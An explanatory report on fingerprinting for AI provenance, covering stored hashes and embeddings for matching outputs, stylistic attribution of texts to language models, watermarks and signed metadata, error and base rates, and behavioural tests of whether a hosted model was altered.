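# Content fingerprints for tracing AI outputs and behavioural fingerprints for checking model integrity

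## Where an output came from, and whether a model is unchanged

In AI research, a fingerprint is usually identifying information that someone computes from a model's outputs or behaviour without first planting a mark there. A content fingerprint helps to establish the provenance of a text, image or recording, meaning which model or service produced it. A behavioural fingerprint records how a model answers chosen inputs. Its holder can later use it to check model integrity, meaning whether the model in use is still the approved one, without unauthorised changes.

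A method's success at tracing outputs to their source is a poor guide to how well it can check whether a model is unchanged, and the reverse is also true, even though both jobs involve comparing outputs and researchers use the word "fingerprint" for both. Two cases help to explain why.

Attribution is the task of finding out which model wrote a text. An investigator might have, for example, a suspicious letter that was sent to a newspaper under a false name. The investigator does not know the prompt and cannot ask for a second letter written under the same conditions. Somebody may also have paraphrased the letter, run it through a translator or added sentences of their own. The investigator can only compare the letter with an AI company's records of its outputs, or with samples from models that might have written it.

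A hospital that sends daily queries to a model hosted by an outside company has a different problem. It knows the answers come from the company's servers, but it wants to know whether the model is still the one it approved. It cannot inspect the weights (the learned numbers that determine how the model responds), but it can choose its queries and repeat them as often as its budget allows. It also has a reference model, which is a trusted copy or deployment to compare answers against, or at least a record of that model's answers from the time of approval.

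*The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest form of the hospital's kind of test. The owner of a model records its predictions on a set of inputs before handing it to a hosting provider. Later, the owner sends the same inputs to the hosted model through the provider's API and compares the answers. Disagreements are evidence of tampering. The models in that work are image classifiers that return a single label, so the comparison is easy: an unchanged classifier should normally give the same image the same label every time. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so two answers to one prompt can differ even when nobody has changed the model. The hospital therefore needs repeated queries and a statistical test to tell whether the answers differ by more than chance would explain.

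### What each test has to ignore

A content fingerprint should survive edits to the output. If swapping one synonym could break the match, an investigator would learn very little from a failed comparison. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to identify language models, their training data and their outputs, lists paraphrasing, translation and summarisation among the ordinary changes an identification method should withstand. For images, the equivalents are resizing and recompression.

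A content fingerprint should survive only the edits that leave the content essentially the same, and someone has to decide which edits those are. Collomosse and Parsons (2024), in *To Authenticity, and Beyond!*, describe an image fingerprint that Adobe trained to stay stable when a platform resizes or compresses a picture, but to change when someone alters what the picture shows. Otherwise a doctored photograph would be matched to the original's record.

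An integrity fingerprint has nearly the opposite job, because it should react to even small changes in the model. Testers look for sensitive inputs, for which the model's answer is likely to change if someone modifies the model. Hoque and colleagues define an input's sensitivity as the probability that its predicted label changes under a modified model drawn at random from a specified collection. Everyday queries tend to be less sensitive than specially built ones. A lightly modified model still answers most everyday queries as before, so the hospital's staff might not notice the change in normal use.

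The same test must not flag harmless variation in how a model is served, which is common with language models. Liu and colleagues say that tests based on a model's behaviour are disturbed by the randomness settings for choosing words, refusal and safety policies, filters on prompts, the amount of text already in the conversation, and differences in the system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator places before the user's message). Rewording the system prompt could alter hundreds of answers without changing the weights.

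Which changes to a model count as harmless depends on what the check is for. In their survey, Liu and colleagues list quantisation (storing a model's weights at lower numerical precision so that it needs less computing power), fine-tuning (further training on new data) and pruning (deleting weights that matter little) as benign changes, after which a claim about the model's identity should still hold. Hoque and colleagues include versions of all three among the modifications that an integrity test should expose, along with backdoors and targeted attacks. Neither list is wrong. The survey is mostly about recognising a model and its descendants, including through ownership fingerprints, which are evidence that one model was copied or derived from another. For the hospital, though, a quantised model may well be one that nobody evaluated for clinical use. No statistic can settle whether the hospital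 should tolerate quantisation, so it has to decide, write the decision into its approval and choose a test to match.

This is why the investigator and the hospital cannot use each other's methods. The investigator cannot put a sensitive input to the model after the fact, and a letter already in circulation is unlikely to be the answer to one. The hospital could in principle check each day's answers against a database of the company's recorded outputs, but every answer would match perfectly even if the company had swapped the model, as long as it kept recording.

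### Two things called a content fingerprint

In policy documents and media standards, a content fingerprint is a stored fingerprint, meaning a compact description of one output kept in a database for later matching. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for recording where media came from. Its glossary defines a fingerprint as a group of "inherent properties computable from digital content" that identify a file or an almost identical copy. In the glossary's example, a file has lost its provenance record, and anyone holding the file can compute its fingerprint, search a database and recover a copy with the record intact. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary code from June 2026, uses the word in the same sense.

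The description can be a hash, a short code that a fixed procedure computes from the content. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview by the US standards agency NIST, treats "hashes" and "digital fingerprints" as synonyms and distinguishes two kinds. A cryptographic hash changes if a single pixel or letter changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash stays nearly the same when someone slightly alters an image or recording, so it can also find near copies. The description can also be an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar items get similar numbers.

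Much machine-learning research uses "content fingerprint" in a different sense, to mean a regularity that a model leaves in its outputs without anyone having put it there, also called an intrinsic trace. In text, this may be a tendency to use certain words, sentence structures or ways of laying out an answer. Liu and colleagues define content fingerprinting entirely in this sense, as inferring the source model from unintended regularities in the output. Researchers usually collect many texts of known origin, measure their regularities or train a classifier on them, and then check which model's outputs a new text most resembles.

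A stored fingerprint is tied to one item, and it can be linked to a model only if somebody recorded the item when the model produced it. If the letter came from a model running on its author's own laptop, there is probably no such record. An investigator can use an intrinsic trace without a record of the letter, but needs samples from the right candidate model, and that model must write in a way that others do not. A stored fingerprint can in principle single out one output among millions, but a trace can at best point to a source, and two versions of the same model may well leave traces too similar to separate.

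### Watermarks, signed metadata and loose terminology

Two other techniques answer the investigator's question by adding something to the output. A watermark is a signal that someone deliberately puts into an output or a model, usually so that it can be detected with a secret key. In one common scheme for text, described by NIST, a hash function divides the possible next words into a "green" and a "red" list at each step, and the model slightly favours the green words. Readers don't notice, but a detector that can reconstruct the lists finds more green words than chance would produce. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) compares watermarks with stored fingerprints. A watermark can be read without searching a database, but someone has to embed it before release, others may remove it, and an investigator can learn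 nothing from its absence in content that nobody marked. A fingerprint requires no change to the content and works on an existing archive, but every search carries some risk of matching the wrong item.

Signed metadata is a description attached to a file, such as the name of the tool that made an image and the date, with a digital signature that exposes later tampering. Under the C2PA standard, the signed record includes a cryptographic hash of the content, which ties the record to that exact file. Because the match must be exact, the link breaks easily. A screenshot does not carry the record, and many platforms have stripped such data from uploads. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), warns that a valid signature establishes who signed the record and that nobody has altered it since, but believing the content still depends on how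 far one trusts the signer.

Fingerprints have one advantage over both because, as Collomosse and Parsons point out, they are passive, so the file contains nothing for anyone to strip out. But nobody can tell from a bare image whether it ever had a provenance record, and a web browser would have to look up every unlabelled picture on a page to find out.

The most useful way to separate fingerprints from watermarks is Liu and colleagues' distinction between similarity matching and keyed verification. Watermarks use keyed verification, in which the verifier uses a key to check the suspect item for a mark that the key-holder planted. Fingerprints use similarity matching, which needs no planted mark. The verifier extracts the same kind of evidence from the suspect item and a known source, then judges whether the two are close enough. Conclusions from similarity are generally probabilistic, because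 an unrelated source can happen to look alike.

The scheme does not fully cover the two opening cases. Stored fingerprints work by similarity and use no key, but they require preparation in advance, much as watermarks do, and they fall outside the survey's definition of content fingerprinting. The survey organises the field around two tasks, protecting assets and tracing provenance. It does not treat model integrity as a separate task, although it describes behavioural fingerprints at length as a way of recognising a model. In a footnote, NIST treats deciding whether a model is the same as a known one, or a slightly altered version of it, as a "different task setting" from watermarking content, and does not cover it.

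Authors don't follow these definitions consistently. Liu and colleagues complain of "terminological confusion", citing secret trigger phrases that produce a planted response, which one group of researchers calls "instructional fingerprinting" and another "backdoor watermarking". *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (2026) uses "invasive fingerprinting" as another name for model watermarking. It also counts as fingerprinting a statistical test for whether two models' outputs differ in distribution, which is closer to what the hospital needs. *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection* (2025) objects that some methods presented as fingerprints "actually belong to watermarking", since they change how the model is trained. "Integrity" is ambiguous too. Young and colleagues mean the integrity of a photograph or recording,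 so their work would be little help to a hospital worried about a model swap. It is safer to classify a new paper by what the verifier holds and whether anyone planted a signal beforehand than by its title.

### Error rates and base rates

Any of these tests can go wrong in two directions, and two rates describe how often. The true positive rate is the share of cases with the property in question that the test correctly flags. The false positive rate is the share of cases without the property that the test wrongly flags. If P cases have the property and N do not, and the test flags TP of the first group and FP of the second, then

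TPR = TP / P and FPR = FP / N.

The investigator and the hospital test for different properties. The investigator tests whether a particular model wrote the text, so a match is a positive result and a false positive means accusing the wrong model. The hospital tests whether its model has changed, so a mismatch is the positive result and a false positive is an alarm about an unchanged model. A stricter standard for what counts as a match therefore reduces the investigator's false accusations but increases the hospital's false alarms.

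Neither rate gives the probability that a flag is right. That also depends on the base rate, the share of cases that have the property to begin with. Suppose a detector catches 95% of a model's texts and wrongly flags 1% of other texts, and that 1 text in 200 in some collection really is the model's. Out of 20,000 texts, 100 are the model's and 19,900 are not. The detector flags 95 of the first group and 199 of the second. Of the 294 flagged texts, 95 are the model's, which is about 32%. As a formula:

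(0.95 × 0.005) / (0.95 × 0.005 + 0.01 × 0.995) ≈ 0.32.

So roughly two flags in three are wrong, even though the detector sounds very accurate. If the investigator already has other grounds for thinking there is an even chance that the model wrote the letter, the same flag is right about 99% of the time. For 95% of flags in the original collection to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 4,000. Liu and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report the true positive rate at a fixed, stated ceiling on false positives, because a single accuracy figure doesn't show the false positive rate, which matters most when the property is rare.

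Small error rates add up when a test is repeated. If the hospital runs one test a day with a 1% false positive rate, it should expect three or four false alarms a year even if the model never changes. If the tests are independent, the chance of a year without a false alarm is below 3%. Database searches have the same problem, because each stored item is another chance for a wrong match. Kazempourradi and colleagues say a service with millions of items can tolerate at most one false match in ten million comparisons. Even at that rate, a query with no true match among a million stored items has close to a 10% chance of matching at least one of them, if the comparisons are independent.

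### Closed and open sets

Attribution experiments often use a closed set, in which the true source is known to be among the candidates. For example, a classifier might be given texts from ten models and have to pick which of the ten wrote each text. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time, so 90% accuracy is impressive for that task.

The investigator's letter comes from an open set, meaning that its source may be a model the researcher never sampled, a private modification of a public model, or a person. A classifier that must choose one of its ten candidates will be wrong about every such text, however accurate it was in the experiment, so it needs a "none of these" option.

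*Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) distinguishes two tasks. The first is to check a claim that a particular model generated an image. The second, "identification (with rejection)", is to determine whether any known model generated the image and, only if so, to name it. The paper's "fingerprints" are bit strings that a distributor embeds in advance, which this report calls watermarks, but the same distinction applies to intrinsic traces. Rejection needs a threshold, and the false positive rate at that threshold means little unless researchers measured it on sources they had kept out of the candidate list.

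The hospital's question is a claim check, with the reference model as the only candidate. Its task is easier than the investigator's because it doesn't need to work out what replaced the approved model. But the possible replacements are still an open set. Hoque and colleagues note that one modification may change an input's label while another leaves it the same, so test inputs that expose every altered model in an experiment can still miss a kind of alteration the experimenters did not try.

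## Matching an output against stored records

The investigator can trace the letter most easily when the company that runs the model has kept a searchable database of its outputs. Each time the model produces an output, the company computes a fingerprint and stores it with the model's name and the time. When someone submits a suspect text months later, the company computes its fingerprint by the same procedure, finds the most similar one in the database, and reports a match if the two are similar enough. The matching entry contains the model's name, so nobody has to recognise the model's style, as they would without records.

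How well this works depends mostly on what kind of fingerprint the company stores and how much similarity it demands.

### Exact and perceptual hashes

A cryptographic hash is the strictest option because it finds only exact copies. SHA-256, which C2PA recommends for its signed records, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit code. In practice, different files never get the same code, so false matches are not a concern. A computer can look up a code in a huge database almost instantly.

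Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes. One of the simplest, the average hash, is easy to work out by hand. Shrink the picture to a small grid of grey squares, find their average brightness, and write 1 for each square that is brighter than the average and 0 for each of the others. Programs usually use an 8-by-8 grid, which gives 64 bits. A 3-by-3 grid is enough to show the idea, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 255 (white):

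```
200  180   60
190   90   50
 70   40   20
```

The nine values add up to 900, so the average is 100. Reading row by row, the hash is 110 100 000. Brightening the whole picture by 20 also raises the average by 20, so every bit stays the same. Pasting a white object into the bottom right corner raises that square from 20 to 200 and the average to 120. The hash becomes 110 100 001, which differs from the original in one bit. Mirroring the original picture left to right changes the hash to 011 001 000, which differs in four bits.

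This hash barely changes when the object is pasted in, although the picture now shows something different. Mirroring changes almost half the bits, although anyone would still recognise the picture. Newer perceptual hashes, such as the Adobe fingerprint that Collomosse and Parsons describe, use neural networks that learn which edits to ignore.

The company also has to decide how many differing bits still count as a match. If the 64 bits of unrelated pictures were as random as coin flips, two such pictures would differ by 8 bits or fewer about once in 3.6 billion comparisons, and by 10 bits or fewer about once in 100 million. Allowing two more differing bits would therefore produce about 36 times as many false matches. The bits of real pictures are much less random because many pictures share features, such as a bright sky above dark ground. The true rates are therefore higher, and the company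 has to measure them on real pictures.

### Embeddings and nearest-neighbour search

A paraphrased text may share few exact phrases with the original, so a company can store embeddings, which are meant to place texts with similar meanings close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, so the two are very similar. For (3, 4) and (4, −3) it is 0. Real embeddings often have hundreds of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. The search computes the similarity between the suspect text and every stored text, keeps the highest score, and reports a match if that score is above a threshold T. With a lower T, the company catches more of the heavily reworded copies but also flags more human texts that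 happen to resemble a stored text.

Comparing a text with every record takes longer as the database grows. Approximate search is faster because the software groups similar records in advance and searches only the groups most likely to contain a match, but it occasionally misses the closest record.

### Searching for paraphrased text

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this approach in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. They trained a model called DIPPER to reword whole paragraphs and used it on the outputs of three language models. They compared several ways of recognising the reworded texts, setting each method's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of human-written texts.

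Rewording made the other methods much less effective. On long answers written by GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019, detection of a text watermark fell from 100% to 55.8% under the heaviest rewording. Detection by DetectGPT, which relies on the probability a language model assigns to the text, fell from 74.9% to 7.6%. A search through 3,000 stored outputs still found 97.8% of the reworded answers, and 95.2% when the database also held the other two models' answers to the same questions.

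Those figures come from BM25, a long-established search-engine formula that scores texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight. An embedding, which compares texts by meaning, found only 75.4% in the larger of the two databases. The human texts used to set the threshold answered the same questions as the models, so many of them were probably close in meaning to some model's answer. Word overlap may have done better because names and technical terms tend to survive rewording.

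A company would store far more than three thousand outputs, so Krishna and colleagues also built two databases of 15 million outputs each, one in the style of Project Gutenberg books and the other in the style of Wikipedia. At the same 1% false positive rate, increasing the database from one million to 15 million records reduced the share of reworded passages found from 98.3% to 97.3% for books and from 90.0% to 80.4% for Wikipedia. Detection falls because a larger database gives each human-written text more chances to resemble a stored output. The threshold has to rise to keep false positives at 1%, and more paraphrases then fall below it.

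Passage length mattered even more. In a database of two million records, the search found fewer than a quarter of reworded passages when the researchers cut them to about 20 words. Detection improved quickly as passages got longer and began to level off at around 50 words.

These results are now three years old, and the models are older, but one of the paper's arguments still holds. Krishna and colleagues argued that better models don't make a database search impossible, because the search depends on whether the company stored the text and not on how human it sounds. An unedited copy of a stored output always matches, however good the model is. Their argument was a reply to other researchers, who had claimed that detecting AI text must become impossible as models come to write like people.

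The paraphrasing results are harder to apply today because the experiment reworded each text only once, with a 2023 paraphraser. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, reports that five rounds of rewording cut the accuracy of such searches by 75% in one test. The survey leaves open whether the reworded texts kept their meaning. If they didn't, the search was arguably right to reject them. Krishna and colleagues had expected repeated rewording to change the text too much to be useful.

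In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), a later study of AI-text detectors in general, paraphrasing still reduced the share of AI texts that nine detectors caught at a fixed threshold. The study also altered human texts, and detectors with thresholds meant to flag 1% of human texts flagged up to 98% of the altered ones. Retrieval might not fail in the same way, but its 1% figure also comes from unaltered human texts. A provider would need to check what happens when people run their own writing through a paraphraser.

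### False matches in a very large database

If each comparison with an unrelated record has a probability p of producing a false match, and the database holds N unrelated records, the chance of at least one false match in a search is

1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−pN),

provided the comparisons are independent. With p at one in a billion and a billion stored items, pN is 1 and the chance is about 63%. To bring it down to 1%, the company would need a false match rate of about one in 100 billion per comparison.

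The 1% false-match rate in the 2023 experiment applied to a whole search, which is much stricter than 1% per comparison. With 15 million independent comparisons per search, it works out to about one false match per 1.5 billion comparisons. If a company kept the same threshold as its database grew to a billion records, about half of searches for human-written texts would produce a false match. Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a chatbot answering five million queries a day would accumulate almost two billion records in a year.

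This is only a rough guide, because comparisons are not really independent. A letter about a popular subject has far more close neighbours than one about an obscure subject. Krishna and colleagues were fairly optimistic that matching would work at scale, partly because long texts on the same subject soon diverge. They also pointed out that a human text may share a little with thousands of records without closely resembling any one of them. They estimated that generating a billion outputs would cost about $1 million, so probably only a company with its own logs could test this on that many records.

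Image researchers have the same difficulty measuring very rare errors. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which studies how to protect perceptual hashes from attack, tests each hash for accidental matches on 2,000 pairs of unrelated images. That is enough to detect a defence that makes false matches common. But finding no false matches in 2,000 independent pairs would only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about one in 670. Supporting a claim of one in a billion would take about three billion comparisons without an error.

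A company can also search fewer records, which is one reason to store the time of each output. If the billion records are spread evenly over a year and the investigator knows which week the letter dates from, the chance of a false match falls from 63% to about 2%. A second, independent check, such as a watermark test, helps even more. If a false match has only a one in 1,000 chance of passing the second check, the chance of a false match that passes both is about 0.1%, even when the search covers the whole year.

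### Recovering metadata that a platform has removed

For pictures, audio and video, a fingerprint can also lead to a signed description of the file, which may be more informative than a company's own log entry. C2PA calls this description a "manifest" and uses the term "hard binding" for the cryptographic hash that ties it to the exact file. A "soft binding" is a fingerprint or watermark that can be used to find the manifest again after a website has resized the picture or removed the manifest.

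C2PA illustrates this with a news photograph. The photographer's camera and editing software attach a manifest. A publisher computes a perceptual hash of the finished image, adds it to the manifest, signs the result and stores a copy in a database run by a group of news organisations. A social media site then resizes the image and drops the manifest. A reader who wants to know where the photograph came from can right-click on it, and a browser plug-in computes the hash and sends it to the database. The reader checks that the stored picture returned by the database is the same photograph, then reads the manifest. If an AI tool had made the image and attached a manifest, the recovered manifest would identify the image as AI-generated.

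The signature shows that nobody has altered the manifest, but the hard binding inside it matches the original file, not the resized copy. Only the fingerprint and the visual check connect the copy to the manifest. C2PA warns that different pictures can produce the same soft binding, by accident or because someone has attacked the hash. Its guidance therefore forbids using a soft binding in place of a hard one and recommends that a person confirm matches, for example by looking at a thumbnail.

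An invisible watermark can carry an identifier that points to a picture's manifest, but someone might copy the watermark onto a different picture. To catch this, C2PA suggests storing a fingerprint of the original picture in the manifest. Software can then compare it with a fingerprint of the suspect picture and reject the manifest if the two differ. If there is no watermark, software can use the fingerprint to find the manifest instead.

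Soft bindings can also expose a false history. In another of C2PA's examples, someone takes an old video of civil unrest, replaces its manifest with a newly signed one, and presents it as recent. A news producer searches by fingerprint and finds the original manifest, with an earlier date. Both signatures are valid, so the producer still has to judge which manifest to believe, but the earlier date is strong evidence against the newer manifest.

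Matching works only if somebody has deposited a manifest. There is no central database, and the reader's software has to know which fingerprint method to use and which service to query. C2PA maintains a list of approved methods and a standard way to send searches, which should make it easier for separate databases to work together.

### Missing records and misleading matches

An AI company's database covers only its own outputs, so an investigator might have to ask every major provider, and none of them would have a record if the model ran on the letter writer's own computer. Krishna and colleagues note that watermarks have a similar gap, because a person who runs an open model can generate text without the watermark. An unsuccessful search is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the letter. The letter may have come from a company that keeps no records or has since deleted the conversation.

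A match can also be misleading. Thousands of people may receive the same one-sentence translation, and a human translator might well produce it too. Krishna and colleagues consider it hard or even impossible to identify AI text when the possible answers are so limited. A company could refuse to report matches for short texts, but then it could not help trace many fake reviews and social media posts.

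Even a long and exact match does not show that the model composed the text. Language models can reproduce famous passages such as the Gettysburg Address, and Lincoln's words then enter the database as a model's output. Krishna and colleagues suggest also searching the model's training data to identify memorised passages. This would not help a student who asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in their own essay, because the essay would appear almost word for word in the database but not in the training data. The student's prompt would show that the model did not compose the essay, but only if the company had stored it, and storing prompts would be more intrusive than storing outputs.

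The stored time can rule out some mistaken attributions. If the newspaper received the letter before the earliest matching record was stored, the letter cannot have come from that output. But no fingerprint shows who published something. The person who posted a picture may have copied it from a stranger who asked the model for it.

Attackers can also alter an image so that its perceptual hash no longer matches. *Double Down on Defense* tests a defence for eight perceptual hashes against such attacks, including attacks that adapt to the defence. A second signal, such as a watermark, helps most when the attacker would have to defeat it separately. If the same edit defeats both the watermark and the fingerprint, they provide less protection than they appear to.

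### Keeping records without exposing users

A complete log of a chatbot's answers would contain medical questions, legal problems and drafts of private letters. Even a service that searches the log and answers only yes or no reveals something, because a person can guess what the chatbot told someone and check whether the guess matches. Krishna and colleagues propose limiting the service to trusted users, such as teachers checking for cheating, restricting the number of searches, and removing private details. They also recommend giving only yes-or-no answers, but then an investigator could not compare the text in question with the stored text.

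The company could store only hashes or embeddings and delete the outputs, so that a thief who stole the database would not get readable conversations. However, anyone with a list of ordinary cryptographic hashes could still check whether it contains a guessed text by hashing the guess, and an embedding always preserves some of a text's meaning. Cryptographic hashes reveal less than embeddings but find only exact copies. C2PA also recommends confirming fingerprint matches by looking at the originals, which would be impossible if the company had deleted them.

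C2PA avoids much of this conflict by making storage optional. A photographer who wants credit for a picture has good reason to deposit a manifest and a thumbnail, but someone using a chatbot to write a fraudulent letter does not. An opt-in database is therefore much more useful for supporting honest claims than for catching dishonest ones. C2PA also warns of a privacy risk, since a search may lead to an earlier manifest containing details that its creator later removed.

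The person making the search may need protection too. A journalist, for example, might not want to upload a leaked photograph to an AI company. If the journalist's own computer calculates the fingerprint, the journalist only has to send the company the fingerprint.

### Article 50 and the EU Code of Practice

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the outputs in a machine-readable way and make them detectable as AI-generated, but it does not require providers to keep a database. According to the European Commission, the duty took effect on 2 August 2026, with a transitional period until 2 December for systems already on the market. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice of June 2026.

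The European Commission's Code generally requires signatories to use both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and texts shorter than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) need neither. Signatories may also add logging or fingerprinting. The Code suggests logging for text and fingerprinting for audio and visual content, but neither meets the quality requirements on its own.

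The European Commission's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, from December 2025, was stricter. It would have required signatories to set up fingerprinting or logging "where necessary" to make up for weaknesses in metadata and watermarks. *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, lists the move to an optional measure among the main changes. The final text mentions trade-offs involving privacy, security, scale and cost, which may be why the drafters made the measure optional. The change probably matters most for text. If paraphrasing destroys a letter's watermark, there is no metadata to fall back on, so a log might be the only remaining record of where the letter came from.

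Companies that do keep such records may log only outputs, must delete the logs once they have served their purpose, and must let users control what is logged and for how long. These privacy rules reasonably protect ordinary users, but they probably also let someone who intends to deceive keep incriminating outputs out of the log. Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, notes that the Code does not explain in detail how fingerprinting and logging should work in practice.

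The European Commission (2026) lists 103 organisations that had signed the part of the Code on marking by 18 November 2026. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not xAI, which develops the Grok models. Signing does not commit a company to keeping fingerprints or logs, so an investigator cannot assume that a signatory has a database to search. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, for example, describes plans for watermarks in text and signed metadata in files, the two methods that the Code requires.

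## Identifying the language model behind a text

If no company has a record of the letter, the investigator can look for an intrinsic trace in its style. Classifiers trained to recognise these traces often identify the right model more than 90% of the time when tested on long, unedited answers from a handful of known models. A single letter is much harder to attribute because it may be short, edited, or written by a model missing from the classifier's training data.

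### How a classifier separates two models

To identify which model wrote a text, an investigator sends the same large set of prompts to every candidate model and labels each answer with the model that wrote it. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers, called features, such as how often certain words occur. A learning algorithm then finds the combination of features that best separates the labelled answers, and the investigator tests this combination on answers not used in training. The resulting classifier gives the text a score for each candidate and picks the candidate with the highest score.

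The simplest features are counts of n-grams, which are runs of n neighbouring words or characters. "Such as" is a word 2-gram. A comma, a space and the letters "an" make a character 4-gram, which is common in text by people who put a comma before the "and" in a list, as in "red, white, and blue".

Suppose the letter is 500 words long and there are two candidate models, A and B. The numbers below are invented, but in practice the expected counts would come from samples of each model's writing.

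| Sequence | Expected from A | Expected from B | Found in the letter | Factor in favour of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "such as" | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 14.3 |
| "based on" | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.7 |
| comma, space, "an" | 3 | 1 | 4 | 11.0 |

If each sequence turns up at random at the model's usual rate, the factor in the last column is

(a / b)^n × e^(b − a),

where a and b are the expected counts and n is the count in the letter. The missing "based on" is evidence too, because B would probably have used it. Multiplied together, the three factors favour A by about 425 to 1.

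That figure overstates the evidence, because the sequences are not independent. A letter full of lists will contain both more commas and more uses of "such as", whoever wrote it. The calculation also compares only A with B. If a third model or a person wrote the letter, the ratio could be just as high.

Real classifiers use thousands of sequences and learn a weight for each one from the labelled texts, which partly corrects for the overlap. Many also use TF-IDF, a formula that gives less weight to sequences found in nearly every text. *Your Large Language Models are Leaving Fingerprints* (McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues, 2025) showed that simple classifiers using n-grams of words, characters and parts of speech could tell models apart, and that the patterns carried over across subject areas.

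### Why models write differently

Training data is probably the largest cause of the differences between models' writing. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (Suzuki, Ri and Takase, 2025) tested six public base models, which have learned to continue a text but have not been trained further as assistants. The best classifier identified the right model 85% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Some of the most telling features looked like leftovers from web pages. One model often produced "XXXX", a string that websites use to hide phone numbers and e-mail addresses, and another often produced the symbols that mark headings.

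Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, adds more habits. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned two base models, Llama and Gemma, on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. They also trained two copies of a third base model, Qwen, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's. A classifier could tell those copies apart with 98.9% accuracy. Style can therefore pass from one model to another through training data, so the style of a text may point to a model whose answers another developer used for training, rather than to the model that wrote it.

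The tokenizer may also affect a model's style. It divides text into the tokens that a model chooses among, so models with different tokenizers choose from different sets of tokens. There is little direct evidence of how much this matters. Suzuki and colleagues used the same tokenizer for every model they trained themselves, so their experiments can't show its effect.

Random differences in training are enough to make the text of otherwise identical models partly distinguishable. Suzuki and colleagues trained three small models on the same 100 billion tokens and changed only the random seed, a number that determines the model's initial weights and the order of the training text. A classifier identified the right model 46% of the time, against 33% for guessing. When only the initial weights differed, it was right 40% of the time. The effect is weak, and it shrank as the models trained for longer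 on the same data. Companies almost never train on identical data, so the differences between their models are much larger.

*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) also found patterns specific to the random seed, and these survived training even when the models saw identical data in the same order. But its statistical tests compare whole models, so an investigator who had only the text of one letter could not use them.

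### What remains after editing

Sun and colleagues ran the best-known test of identifying which commercial chatbot wrote a text. They collected 11,000 answers from each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, using the same prompts for all five. They adapted a language model as a classifier, trained it on 10,000 answers per chatbot and tested it on the rest. It identified the correct chatbot 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

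To find out which features identify a model, Sun and colleagues altered the answers and trained a new classifier on each altered version. After they removed punctuation and shuffled the words, accuracy was still 88.9%, so most of the identifying information is in the model's choice of words. Shuffling the letters reduced accuracy to 39.1%. When they kept only the layout, such as headings, bold type and lists, and replaced all the text with "xxx", accuracy was 73.1%.

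They also had another model, GPT-4o mini, rewrite the answers. Accuracy was 91.4% after paraphrasing, 91.8% after translation into Chinese and 58.1% after each answer was summarised in one paragraph. A summary keeps little of the original wording, so models must also differ in what they mention. For example, ChatGPT tended to explain at length, while Claude kept to the main points.

These results somewhat overstate how well the method would work in a real investigation, because each classifier learned from texts that the same model had rewritten in the same way as the test texts. An investigator doesn't know whether somebody paraphrased the letter, or with what tool, and would have to guess when preparing the training texts.

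Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, looked more closely at what editing removes. They gave 799 mostly open-ended prompts to newer models, one from each of eight families, including Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1. They compared four groups of features using logistic regression, a simple classifier. They then removed what they call surface cues by cutting up to 15 words from each end of an answer and stripping its formatting, capitalisation and punctuation. Separately, they had GPT-4o mini paraphrase the answers. The table shows the percentage of answers the classifier identified correctly. Guessing would give 12.5%.

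| Features | Original | Surface cues removed | Paraphrased | Paraphrased and surface cues removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, layout, punctuation, repetition | 52.4 | 25.6 | 48.1 | 23.1 |
| Grammar and vocabulary statistics | 60.7 | 49.6 | 53.3 | 41.8 |
| Word and character n-grams | 80.1 | 67.8 | 68.2 | 53.9 |
| Embedding | 66.0 | 50.9 | 57.8 | 41.9 |
| All four combined | 81.4 | 67.0 | 71.9 | 55.9 |

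The n-grams alone did almost as well as all four groups together. Paraphrasing hardly affected the layout features, probably because GPT-4o mini had instructions to keep the original arrangement of paragraphs and lists. That helps explain why the two kinds of editing together did much more damage than either alone. A letter writer might easily do both by paraphrasing a chatbot's answer and then pasting it into a plain-text e-mail, although most people would leave the capitals and punctuation.

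The 81% accuracy on original answers does not show that newer models are harder to tell apart than the five that Sun and colleagues tested. Modarres and colleagues had eight candidate models instead of five, used a simpler classifier, and trained it on only about 640 answers per model instead of 10,000. Sun and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of training answers up to about 10,000.

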